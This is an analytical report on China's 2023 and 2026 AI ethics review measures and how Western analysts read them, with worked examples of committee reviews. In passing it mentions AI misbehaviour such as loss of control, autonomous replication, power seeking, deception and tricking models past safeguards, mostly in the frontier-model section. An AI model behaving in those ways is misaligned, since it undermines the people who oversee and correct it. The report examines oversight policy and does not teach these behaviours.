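# How Western China analysts interpret China's mandatory AI ethics review

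## What the rules require and who interprets them

China's ethics review rules require an organisation to get an ethics committee's approval before starting scientific research that could harm people, animals, the environment or public order. This kind of review comes from medicine, where hospitals and universities have long used such committees to vet experiments on human subjects. Since December 2023 China has applied it to all the sciences, including artificial intelligence, through the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or "2023 Measures". In April 2026 ten government bodies published further rules for AI alone, the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or "2026 Measures".

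Analysts writing in English interpret these rules in three ways: as a possible tool for AI safety, as political control of content, and as compliance paperwork. Each interpretation relies on particular clauses, and English descriptions of those clauses are not always accurate.

### From a 2021 draft to the 2026 Measures

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) first proposed the duty on 28 July 2021, in a draft policy released for comment. Institutions working in life sciences, medicine, AI or other ethically sensitive research were to set up ethics committees, according to *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. MOST proposed only to study whether to draw up a list of high-risk activities.

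In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the final policy. They changed its title from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions", which CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) flags as a step down in authority. But the content went further than the draft. A national ethics commission now had to draw up the high-risk list, and ministries and local authorities had to arrange for experts to check the committees' decisions about high-risk work.

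The 2023 Measures set out a procedure for carrying out this policy. They were signed on 7 September 2023 by MOST and nine other bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. They were published on 8 October and took effect on 1 December. The covering notice, MOST's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), also records the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body.

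The draft AI rules followed in August 2025, with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in the lead, but sources disagree about the day. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) gives 7 August, citing MIIT's website, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025) dates the consultation from 7 August to 22 September. China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services (Trial Implementation)* (2025) gives 22 August, which would make the consultation a month long. MIIT may have signed the draft on the earlier date and posted it on the later one, but none of the three sources confirms this.

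The ten bodies signed the 2026 Measures on 20 March 2026, and the notice came out on 2 April, according to the official text reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) uses the signing date. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the Measures on 3 April, and some commentators took that as the date of issue. The final article puts the Measures into force on the day of issue, which is 20 March according to the Chinese text that the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026). *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, dates both publication and entry into force to 2 April. That date is more practical, since few developers could have complied with the rules before they were published.

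The military committee that signed the 2023 Measures did not sign the AI rules, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator, is a signatory for the first time. MOST still coordinates ethics review across all sciences, and MIIT leads on AI. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme, starting in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

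### How a review works

Some, but not necessarily all, universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must have an ethics committee. Article 9 of the 2026 Measures ties this duty to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. In CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), Article 4 covers organisations in fields such as AI "whose research involves sensitive S&T ethics areas" (S&T means science and technology). The introduction to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an unofficial translation of the 2026 Measures, extends the duty to every organisation that develops AI, which is more than the cross-reference supports. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee is not able to review a given project, can commission a service centre, an outside body supervised by national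 or local authorities. A developer with no employer must use a service centre.

Article 2 applies the review requirement to AI research, development and similar work in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It sets no threshold for computing power, number of users or model capability, so whether a project needs review depends largely on how project leaders and committees judge its risk.

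A committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. The organisation pays for the staff and the office and must keep the committee independent. At least five members must attend a full review, and a decision needs the support of two thirds of those present, which means four if five attend. The seven-member minimum and the two-thirds rule come from the 2023 Measures, which fill the gaps in the 2026 text. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a briefing from a European project on Chinese standards, gives five as the typical minimum size of a committee, but five is the quorum for a full review.

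The project leader applies with a plan, a risk assessment and a signed commitment to ethics and research integrity. The plan covers the project's purpose, staff and funding, the algorithms and how they work, the data sources, the testing methods, and the intended products and users. The risk assessment comes with measures for monitoring, prevention and emergencies.

The committee then picks a route. Two members can handle a simplified review if the risk is no greater than in daily life, if an approved plan changes only slightly, or if a follow-up concerns a project without major changes. A negative opinion, a doubt or a disagreement between them moves the case to the full procedure, which concentrates on six matters:

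- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** how the developers choose training data and design the system, and what they do to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", a phrase that Geopolitechs connects with software that manages drivers and couriers.
- **Controllability and trustworthiness:** whether the system holds up in open environments, in extreme situations and under interference; whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation; and whether there are plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.
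- **Transparency and explainability:** whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, operating logic and potential risks, and use effective technical means to make it easier to explain.
- **Traceable responsibility:** whether logs record each stage of data, algorithm, model and system, and whether the staff have the right qualifications.
- **Privacy:** whether private data have enough protection during collection, storage and use.

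Once an application is accepted, the committee has 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, refuse it, or require changes and review it again. Geopolitechs translates the last outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese means review again after modification, so the developer needs a second decision before starting. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the committee or service centre that made the decision. If that body finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide afresh within seven working days. Neither set of rules creates an outside appeal body.

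After approving a project, the committee generally reviews it again at least every 12 months and can suspend or terminate it if its risks have changed. In a public emergency, the committee can use a faster review process, which generally takes no more than 72 hours.

Organisations must register their committees on a national platform within 30 days of setting them up, and must file a report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. They have to register a project only if it is on the official high-risk list. Officials therefore learn about most reviews from the annual reports, if at all.

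SESEC points out that the 2026 Measures set no penalties of their own. Article 32 relies on the penalties in laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 Measures define violations more precisely, including forging review documents, starting without approval and going beyond the approved scope.

### The re-examination list

Some projects need expert re-examination, a second review that government organises after the committee has given its preliminary approval. An annex to the 2026 Measures names three kinds of AI development, which MIIT repeats in its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026):

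1. systems that fuse human and machine and have a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
2. algorithmic models, applications and systems with the capacity to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
3. automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy, for settings that involve risks to safety or personal health.

The three AI items above appear in almost the same words in the 2023 list, which has seven entries. The other four concern biology and medicine, such as the synthesis of new species and clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces. CSET has "health" in the first AI item of the 2023 list and "life and health" in its translation of the 2025 draft, but little else differs. Officials left the AI categories unchanged after two and a half years of rapid AI development, and none of the three mentions general-purpose or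 frontier models. Control of the list did change. MOST published the 2023 list, whereas MIIT and MOST, together with other departments, draw up and adjust the AI list.

The second item is slightly ambiguous. CSET's English version joins the two capacities, mobilising opinion and guiding consciousness, with "or", but the Chinese wording in MIIT's explanation uses a word that normally means "and". If a system needs both capacities to qualify, the category is narrower than CSET's version suggests, though Chinese drafting often leaves such lists open to either reading.

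In the re-examination, a panel of at least five experts, from the relevant field and from ethics and law, considers whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and whether it is reasonable, partly in light of "the actual situation of China's S&T development". Members of the original committee may not take part. The panel can only approve or disapprove, and approval requires the votes of two thirds of all its experts.

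### An example: a medical triage system

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou develops software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department and sends them to treatment without a nurse's approval. A mistake could kill a patient, so the project falls within Article 2, and the project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. The application describes the hospital records used for training, the ranking method, the tests, and what staff should do if the software fails.

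Five of the committee's seven members meet. They would assess fairness by asking whether the records under-represent some groups of patients, and controllability by asking whether a nurse can overrule a ranking. If no member knows emergency medicine, the committee can invite a non-voting adviser.

The committee must also decide whether the project belongs on the re-examination list. The setting involves risks to health, but the Measures do not define "a high degree of autonomy". If a nurse had to confirm every ranking, the company could argue that the system falls outside the third category and needs no second review. Here the software acts alone, so the committee gives preliminary approval within 30 days and the company applies for expert re-examination, unless Article 26 waives that step because another licensing or filing regime already covers ethics.

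Because the company is private, it applies to the responsible department of Zhejiang province. A centrally owned state enterprise would apply to the relevant ministry in Beijing. The provincial department convenes the expert panel, or delegates the work to a service centre, and answers within 30 days. The company's own committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. The two reviews can take about 60 days from acceptance to decision, plus any extension and the time to prepare the second application.

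After the project is approved, the company has 30 days to register it on the national platform. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months instead of every 12, and the annual filing must include a progress report. If the company later wants the software to discharge patients as well as rank them, the project leader must report the change, and a major change in risk requires a new committee review and re-examination. During an epidemic, the company could request the emergency route, in which the committee generally finishes its part within 36 hours, before the experts begin theirs.

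### Changes between the draft and the final text

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, covered the final text in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the Measures as largely in line with the draft and highlights two of the minor changes.

The 2025 draft required ethics committees only "where conditions permit", or, in CSET's version, of organisations "with the necessary prerequisites". The drafters replaced this phrase with a reference to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. This makes the duty firmer for organisations doing sensitive work, since they can no longer cite a lack of resources as a reason not to have a committee. But organisations can still send their projects to a service centre, so the practical effect may be modest.

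The second is a new rule against conflicts of interest, which bars a service centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project. Without it, a centre could have checked its own opinion. Concordia also credits the final text with clarifying that service centres may do re-examinations, but the draft already allowed authorities to delegate that work to them.

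Other changes got less attention. The final text has six review criteria, up from five in the draft, with human well-being moved to the top and privacy added as a separate heading. It drops the draft's principle of respect for intellectual property. The article on penalties now names the three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, where the draft named only the law on scientific progress. The draft also required applicants to assess the risks of a technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text mentions only its expected application. This last change matters to anyone interested in dangerous uses of AI, because an application can now be complete without discussing them. The committee could still raise misuse itself under the general question of whether the risks are reasonable.

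### The interpreters

A fairly small group of people shapes what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI rules. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translates and annotates Chinese technology policy. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studies how Chinese officials, scholars and companies develop AI regulations. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, a newsletter based on translations of Chinese writing about AI. All three mostly cover Chinese AI policy in general, so their comments on "China's AI regulation" may not apply to ethics review.

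CSET's main contribution is translation, and its versions are careful, with notes on difficult terms. They also arrive late. The 2025 draft appeared in English in May 2026, after the final text had replaced it. CSET also interprets what it translates. Its summary of the draft describes committees confirming that a technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order", but the articles refer to "public order".

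Concordia AI counts as "Western" only because of its audience. In Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), host Wendell Wallach introduced it as independent and Beijing-based, and asked two of its leaders what would most surprise "largely Western listeners". Its English-language newsletter explains Chinese developments to foreigners. It has also joined the AI safety working group of TC260, one of China's main AI standards bodies, so it takes part in the work it describes. That gives it a closer view of the regulators than a think tank in Washington is likely to get, and perhaps also more reason to soften its criticism of them.

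## The reading as a safety tool

The main reason to think that China's ethics review could restrain dangerous AI is that an ethics committee can stop an AI project before it starts. Other Chinese AI rules mostly take effect when a product is about to reach the public.

Developers of publicly available chatbots and image generators must list them in the algorithm registry, a filing system run by CAC, and give regulators access before launch, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of events in 2024. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only in its own laboratory would have nothing to register. But thieves could still copy the model, staff could misuse it, or it could start acting in ways that nobody at the company could direct or stop, known as loss of control. The ethics rules, by contrast, cover research and development, so they could reach such a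 model before anyone outside the company had used it.

Officials could also make the rules stricter without a new law. MIIT and MOST can change the re-examination list whenever they see a need, for example by adding all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Article 34 of the 2026 Measures lets provinces and ministries write their own more detailed rules, and technical standards could specify which dangers committees should test for.

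Some of the people likely to write those standards already know about the dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under MIIT, helped launch an "AI Safety Benchmark" in April 2024. Concordia AI reports that the benchmark covered science and technology ethics, data security and content security, and included questions about hazardous chemicals and whether a model shows hostility to humanity. Later that year, CAICT published reports that discussed loss of control and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In spring 2026, CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute announced plans for standards on ethics risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' technical skills, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT also said it would explore setting up its own service centre.

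CAICT could fairly easily move questions from its benchmark into an ethics assessment, but it is uncertain whether it will. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control over human-level AI as a risk, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. If the standards follow that ranking, committees will probably spend their time on other things.

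### Concordia AI's judgement since 2023

Concordia AI has commented on ethics review since the 2023 Measures came out, and its optimism has always been conditional. Its October 2023 report, *State of AI Safety in China*, assessed Chinese AI governance in general and judged that China had powerful tools but had not yet applied them to frontier risks, the dangers of the most capable models.

The next issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*, dealt specifically with the ethics rules. Concordia called review during research and development unusual among Chinese regulations and thought the system "may develop into an important tool for AI safety and governance". It took the detail of the 2023 Measures as a sign of careful deliberation and expected that detail to help enforcement. It said the system's significance would depend on how strictly officials enforced it.

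The argument from detail is weaker than it looks because most of the detail concerns procedure, such as who sits on a committee and how many votes a decision needs. This makes it easy to check whether a committee met, but not whether it asked about the right dangers.

In its review of 2024, the first full year under the 2023 Measures, Concordia AI listed science and technology ethics as one of five layers of Chinese AI governance. It considered the year's most notable developments to be in two other layers, national guidance and voluntary standards, and reported nothing new on ethics review. Companies' ethics committees may still have been active, since Concordia also complained of limited transparency about companies' internal safety practices, which include these committees.

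Concordia's staff also saw safety potential in other tools. In *AI Policy in China*, a short talk based on Concordia's research, Kwan Yee Ng (2024) suggested that regulators could use the algorithm registry to address frontier risks. Developers already have to assess the safety of their own models when they register, so if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to include that risk in the assessment. Ng did not mention ethics committees. Registration has the advantage that developers deal directly with a regulator, but it happens later than ethics review.

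In October 2025 China added an article to its Cybersecurity Law that commits the state to improving AI ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article belongs to a chapter on general actions by the state. It therefore gives ethics work political backing but doesn't require committees to do anything new.

When the 2026 Measures came out, Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that "further implementation details will determine the ultimate impact". Its 2023 verdict was similar, but had also predicted that the review would be an important tool. Concordia may have become less hopeful, or may just have lacked space in a short item. After more than two years of mandatory review, its judgement still depended on what officials might do next, and it cited no case in which a committee had stopped or changed a dangerous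 project.

Concordia AI's attention seems to have moved elsewhere since then. The May to October 2026 headlines in the archive of its *AI Safety in China* cover loss of control, open models, a new national safety framework, talks with the United States and, in July, a new edition of its annual report. None mentions ethics review. Headlines are thin evidence, but Concordia AI would probably have featured the committees in those six months if it regarded them as a leading safety tool.

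### From MOST to MIIT

The safety reading also depends on who runs the system. In January 2022 Matt Sheehan compared three Chinese approaches to governing AI, led by CAC, CAICT and MOST. He called MOST's approach the lightest of the three and out of step with Beijing's usual hands-on style, but he expected practical questions to surface first in company ethics committees. MOST had then published only its draft policy, and the system did not yet have voting rules, deadlines or expert re-examination, so "lightest" may no longer be accurate.

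By July 2023 Sheehan thought that MOST's profile might rise. That November, a month before the 2023 Measures took effect, a MOST vice minister represented China at the UK's AI safety summit, according to Concordia AI. Sheehan has also said that MOST was the only ministry to mention loss of control before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. So at the end of 2023, the ministry in charge of ethics review was also the one that had been concerned about loss of control the longest.

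MIIT, which now leads on AI, has the main job of developing industry, and it describes the rules accordingly. In its official explanation, it cites algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of growing ethical risks, and presents ethics governance as a way to safeguard the industry's "high-quality development". Xinhua, reporting on MIIT's pilot programme in May 2026, mentioned discrimination and emotional dependence. A committee could deal with all of these real harms without considering whether a model might help to make a weapon.

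The change of ministry probably makes the safety reading slightly less likely. MOST still helps write the re-examination list, and CAICT, which works on loss of control, belongs to MIIT. A ministry's public explanation of a rule also doesn't have to include every risk its officials worry about.

### How far the autonomy category reaches

Concordia AI found some items on the 2023 re-examination list unclear, and thought the item on highly autonomous decision-making systems "could include a broad category of AI systems". If so, many advanced models would need a second review by outside experts.

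Concordia's paraphrase makes the item look slightly broader than it is. It describes highly autonomous systems that "pose risks to safety or personal health". In the official wording, and in the translation by Geopolitechs, the item covers highly autonomous systems built for settings that carry those risks. The difference doesn't matter for a self-driving car, which is dangerous itself and is built for a dangerous setting. It matters a lot for a general-purpose model. Such a model might pose a risk by helping an attacker shut down a power station, but its developer did not build it for use in power stations.

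Another ambiguity has the opposite effect. The Chinese word for "safety" in this item, *anquan*, also means "security". A broad reading would include a software agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that is free to change a bank's computer systems, even though nobody's health is at stake. A narrow reading would limit the item to physical dangers, such as those in transport, medicine and heavy industry.

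A definition of "high degree of autonomy" may eventually come from outside the ethics system. TC260, the standards body, published a 90-page report on AI agents in spring 2026 that discusses limits on their autonomy and how people can intervene, according to AI Safety in China. The report proposes eight new standards, including one for classifying uses of agents by security. Ethics committees could borrow that classification, but the 2026 Measures don't require them to.

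### A frontier model before the committee

Suppose a company in Beijing plans to train a general-purpose model that is more capable than any it has built before. Its researchers will use the model before the public gets access. The analysis below applies the text of the 2026 Measures to this case, and it is this report's own, not Concordia's or Sheehan's.

The company would find it hard to deny that the project needs review, because a model that can write software and answer questions about biology plausibly poses risks to public order and to life and health.

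The criterion of controllability and trustworthiness is the most relevant of the six. It requires a model to withstand interference, which would include attempts to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. It also covers whether users can control the model. This is close to the problem of loss of control, but the word "users" ("end-users" in CSET's translation of the 2025 draft) is a poor fit. The main worry about advanced AI is that its developers may be unable to correct it or shut it down, possibly during internal testing, when it has no customers. A committee could treat the company's researchers as users, but a chatbot with a working stop button would satisfy the ordinary meaning of the clause.

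The company also needs plans for monitoring and emergencies. The final text seems weaker on this point than the draft, which would have required the plans to be "scientific, appropriate to the circumstances, and operationally feasible". In Geopolitechs' translation of the final version, the committee considers whether the company has made such plans. A strict committee could still judge their quality under the 2023 Measures, which apply to anything the AI rules don't cover.

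Other criteria help indirectly. Logs of the data and the model at each stage would help investigators after an accident. The criterion that a project's benefits justify its risks is broad enough to cover any danger, including misuse, which applicants themselves no longer have to assess.

Timing is a more basic difficulty. In medicine, a committee can usually judge an experiment from its plan, but developers of a frontier model often find out what it can do only after training it, so an application written beforehand is partly guesswork. The best remedy in the Measures is Article 17, which requires the project leader to report changes in risk promptly and allows the committee to then suspend the work. This would apply if the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, but the leader would have to know about it first, and the Measures do not require any test that would reveal it. Without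 such a report, the next review could be up to 12 months away, which is a long time in AI development.

The next step is expert re-examination. For the reasons above, the autonomy category probably doesn't cover the basic model, though it might cover an agent that the company later builds from it for use in hospitals or factories. The category for systems that can mobilise public opinion fits the model better, because millions of people may end up talking to the chatbot. A frontier model could therefore get its second review because of its influence on opinion, and the experts would check an assessment written with that influence in mind.

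Even this second review may not take place, because Article 26 waives it if registration as a generative AI service already covers ethics. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI described registration as testing for political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The technical document behind those tests also urged companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but Ng noted that it had no concrete testing requirements for them. It is also unclear how registration shortly before launch can replace a review meant to happen before development begins. Geopolitechs writes in its introduction that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article in the translation below it contains this requirement. If the requirement does exist, CAC could enforce the committees' decisions by refusing registration.

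The Measures leave out things that some leading scientists have asked for. In autumn 2023, Chinese and Western researchers convened by the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, among others, published a joint statement on the oversight of frontier AI. Concordia AI summarised the statement.

| The scientists' recommendation | Closest provision in the 2026 Measures |
|---|---|
| Governments register models above a capability threshold | Organisations register projects on the re-examination list, which has no capability threshold |
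| Third parties audit model safety and information security | A service centre can review a project if the developer commissions it; no audit of the model itself is required |
| Developers share their risk assessments | The assessment goes to the committee or service centre; authorities receive materials for projects on the list |
| Crossing a clear red line leads to termination | The committee may end a project, but there are no red lines |

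The group named five red lines at a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. Concordia AI lists them as autonomous replication, power seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. None of these appears in the six review criteria.

A determined committee could make up for much of this. The application describes the company's testing methods, so the committee could refuse approval until the company added tests for biological and cyber risks, and it could ask for a new review when training finished. Nothing in the Measures prevents that. But its members would need to know what to ask for, and the rules call for expertise in AI technology, not in dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI counted 24 Chinese research groups with a sustained record of work on frontier safety at the end of 2024, up from 11 in May. Only five were in private companies, where many of the most capable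 models are built. The number may well have grown since then, and companies can recruit members from universities. Companies would also have to want a committee that might delay their most valuable product, when a much less demanding one would satisfy the same rules.

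## The readings as political control and as compliance paperwork

An undemanding ethics committee could still be useful to the Communist Party if it kept developers from building politically unwelcome systems. Many Western analysts see Chinese AI regulation as political control, but most of them are writing about CAC's content rules, not ethics review.

### The "Communist Party-led social order"

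CSET is an exception. The summary at the top of its translation of the 2025 draft describes ethics committees as confirming that a technology does not endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

That phrase does not appear in the article on scope in either the draft or the final text. Both refer to "public order" instead. The Party does not appear anywhere in Geopolitechs' translation of the final text.

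CSET's wording could be defended on two grounds. Article 3 of the 2026 Measures requires developers to comply with the Constitution, and since 2018 the Constitution's first article has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. "Public order" is also an elastic term in Chinese law. The offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a common charge against government critics, counts as a crime against public order.

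But the drafters of the AI rules took both phrases from the 2023 Measures, which apply to every science. The Chinese text of the Measures contains the same reference to the Constitution, so a laboratory that tests drugs on mice has the same duty. Public order appears in a catch-all clause for research that involves neither human subjects nor animals. Neither phrase seems to be an instruction to check the politics of AI systems, though a cautious committee might do so anyway.

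The re-examination list is better evidence for the political reading. Its second category, on systems that can mobilise public opinion, closely resembles the test for CAC's algorithm registry, which covers algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", as translated in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). The list's drafters probably borrowed the content regulator's idea of what makes an algorithm sensitive. A system can therefore need a second review because of its influence on opinion, even if it poses no physical danger.

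### Critiques of Chinese AI regulation in general

Sheehan also ranked the motives behind Chinese AI regulation. The first was to control information for the sake of political and social stability. The second was the social, ethical and economic effects of AI on people in China, a motive he thought observers often overlook. The third was to help China lead the world in AI. The fourth, which he called a "nice-to-have", was to lead the world in regulating it.

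The second motive had practical results. The rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of the Party's alarm in 2017 about ByteDance's news apps, which let software choose what people read. After academics and journalists later documented how algorithms endangered food couriers, officials added protections for workers. The ethics criterion on "algorithmic exploitation" deals with the same problem.

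Sheehan based his ranking on three sets of rules, covering recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) and generative AI. CAC, whose main job is to control online content, led on all three, so he unsurprisingly ranked information control first. He listed the Party's 2022 policy on science ethics as a notable document but analysed it in less depth. He expected the focus on information to widen to industrial and security uses of AI.

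Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined the safety standards that CAC released in March 2025 for generative AI. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and have safeguards against 31 risks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two replied with stock statements about government policy. He concluded that "AI safety" in China puts the regime's political security first.

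Wang (2026) makes a related argument in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Wang describes information control as "a core design requirement" of Chinese AI governance, under which developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's output. Foreign developers can inherit these controls. Wang cites a Ugandan chatbot, built on an Alibaba model, that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

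Both critiques are persuasive about content rules, but neither discusses ethics committees. Wang's article also came out about four weeks before the government published the 2026 Measures.

The critiques themselves give a reason to doubt that ethics review is a censorship tool. If a chatbot already has to pass a large set of political questions before launch, the Party gains little by having an ethics committee repeat the test. The generative AI rules explicitly mention political content, but none of the six ethics review criteria does.

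Geopolitechs sees the 2026 Measures as part of a shift from content security towards broader social harms and worker protection. An analyst at a large Chinese technology company writes the blog, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. The analyst is well placed to watch regulators but may be less free to criticise them.

### A public chatbot under Article 26

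Article 26 connects the ethics rules to CAC's content rules. It allows a project on the re-examination list to skip the second review if another registration, filing or approval system covers the project and includes compliance with ethical requirements. The article gives deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI as examples, and CAC runs the filing system for all three.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to build a chatbot that answers the public's questions about the news. Its ethics committee first reviews the plan against the six criteria, a step Article 26 does not affect. The committee gives preliminary approval but finds that the chatbot could mobilise public opinion, which puts it on the list. The company would normally have to apply to Guangdong province for an expert re-examination, so it asks for a waiver.

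It can easily meet the first condition. A public chatbot that could influence opinion has to go through a CAC security assessment and filing before launch, and the test for whether a system needs them is almost the same as the test for whether it is on the list.

The second condition is less certain. CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis require providers to have a system for ethics review, but its generative AI rules only require them to respect social morality and ethics. An official could accept that requirement as enough or insist that the filing include a real ethical check. Article 26 does not specify who decides. It also makes the waiver optional, so the province could still require the second review.

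If the company gets the waiver, it can start work once its own committee approves. The next outsiders to examine the chatbot may be CAC officials, shortly before launch, applying the standards Colville describes. Those standards cover some ordinary harms as well as politics, but no outside expert will have checked the committee's reasoning.

Article 26 could be a way to keep content control with CAC or simply a way to avoid duplicate reviews. The history supports the second explanation. The 2023 Measures contain a similar waiver for all the sciences, so officials did not invent it for chatbots. MIIT also has an obvious interest in sparing a growing industry two government reviews of the same product. But the drafters of the 2026 Measures chose to name CAC's three regimes, which leaves the most politically sensitive products to the content regulator. Both explanations are probably true.

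Either way, Article 26 weakens the case that ethics review is itself a form of political control. The category on public opinion is the best evidence for that view, but the waiver could remove most public products from the category. This would leave mainly systems the public never uses, such as software a company builds to help a government client plan online campaigns.

### The case that review is paperwork

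Sheehan argued in 2023 that Chinese AI rules change what companies build, and complained that analysts abroad often treat them as "meaningless pieces of paper" because the Party can ignore them whenever it likes. A more specific objection to ethics review is that nearly everyone involved has a reason to approve projects quickly.

The developer appoints and pays for the committee. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) described MOST's early approach as relying on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. That description still largely fits projects not on the list.

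Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* for the Asia Society after an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The report gives some idea of how companies might use this freedom. Based on his contacts, Graylin thinks China's leading AI labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome.

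Triolo was more hopeful, and singled out the Shanghai AI Laboratory for treating safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. The laboratory has government support, though, so its approach may not be typical of private companies. Neither Graylin nor Triolo discusses ethics review, and a lab with little interest in safety research could still have a conscientious committee. But if Graylin is right, companies are less likely to do more than the rules require.

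Service centres create a different incentive, because a centre that depends on commissions has a reason to keep its clients happy. Geopolitechs says approvingly that the 2026 Measures turn AI ethics into "a capability that can be provided and outsourced". There is a good argument for outsourcing, since a start-up with ten employees can hardly staff a seven-member committee, and Article 5 promises more support for small firms. But Article 11 lists both consulting and review among a centre's services, so the rule against conflicts of interest does not stop a centre from advising a company on its application and then judging that application.

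Certification could make ethics review more of a paperwork exercise. Article 9 encourages organisations to have their ethics management systems certified, which gives them something to show customers and officials. In 2022 Sheehan wrote about an earlier scheme in which CAICT and an industry alliance certified facial recognition systems as "trustworthy AI". He thought that rigorous certification might speed up research on explaining how algorithms work, but that otherwise it could "simply turn into a form of bureaucratic rent seeking", with officials profiting from a requirement that added nothing of value.

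Sheehan was not writing about ethics review, and he treated CAICT's certificates and MOST's committees as two separate approaches. The 2026 Measures bring certification and committees together under MIIT, so his warning is more relevant now. CAICT plans standards on ethics review and is also preparing a service centre that will review AI projects and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). The same organisation could then help write a standard, advise a company on how to meet it and decide whether the company had met it.

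The penalties are a further weakness, because Article 32 takes them from other laws. Three of the four laws it names are meant to protect networks, data and personal information. Fines under them can be large, and Wang notes that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law raised some penalties starting in January 2026. But it would be hard to use these three laws against a company whose committee carelessly approved a project that breached neither security nor privacy. The fourth, the law on scientific progress, does deal with research ethics.

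Companies' behaviour could help show whether a rule is just paperwork. For comparison, ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, discussed CAC's December 2025 draft rules on AI companions, which required separate consent before a company could train its models on users' conversations. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, predicted that AI companies would collectively object. Ding added that CAC had made concessions before. Its draft rules on generative AI required developers to ensure that their training data were accurate, but the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

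These disputes concern other regulations, but they suggest that Chinese companies resist rules that burden them. Similar complaints about ethics committees would suggest that the committees were hindering developers. Ding and DigiChina do not appear to have commented directly on the ethics review rules, though their archives are large and could easily contain a passing mention that was missed.

### The 2026 pilot and other evidence of practice

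Local authorities and companies have set up parts of the system. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guide to ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), that lists the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need review. In June 2026 the social networking company Soul App created an AI ethics and governance committee, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). But having a committee is weak evidence that a company takes ethics review seriously, since a company that treated review as paperwork would have one too.

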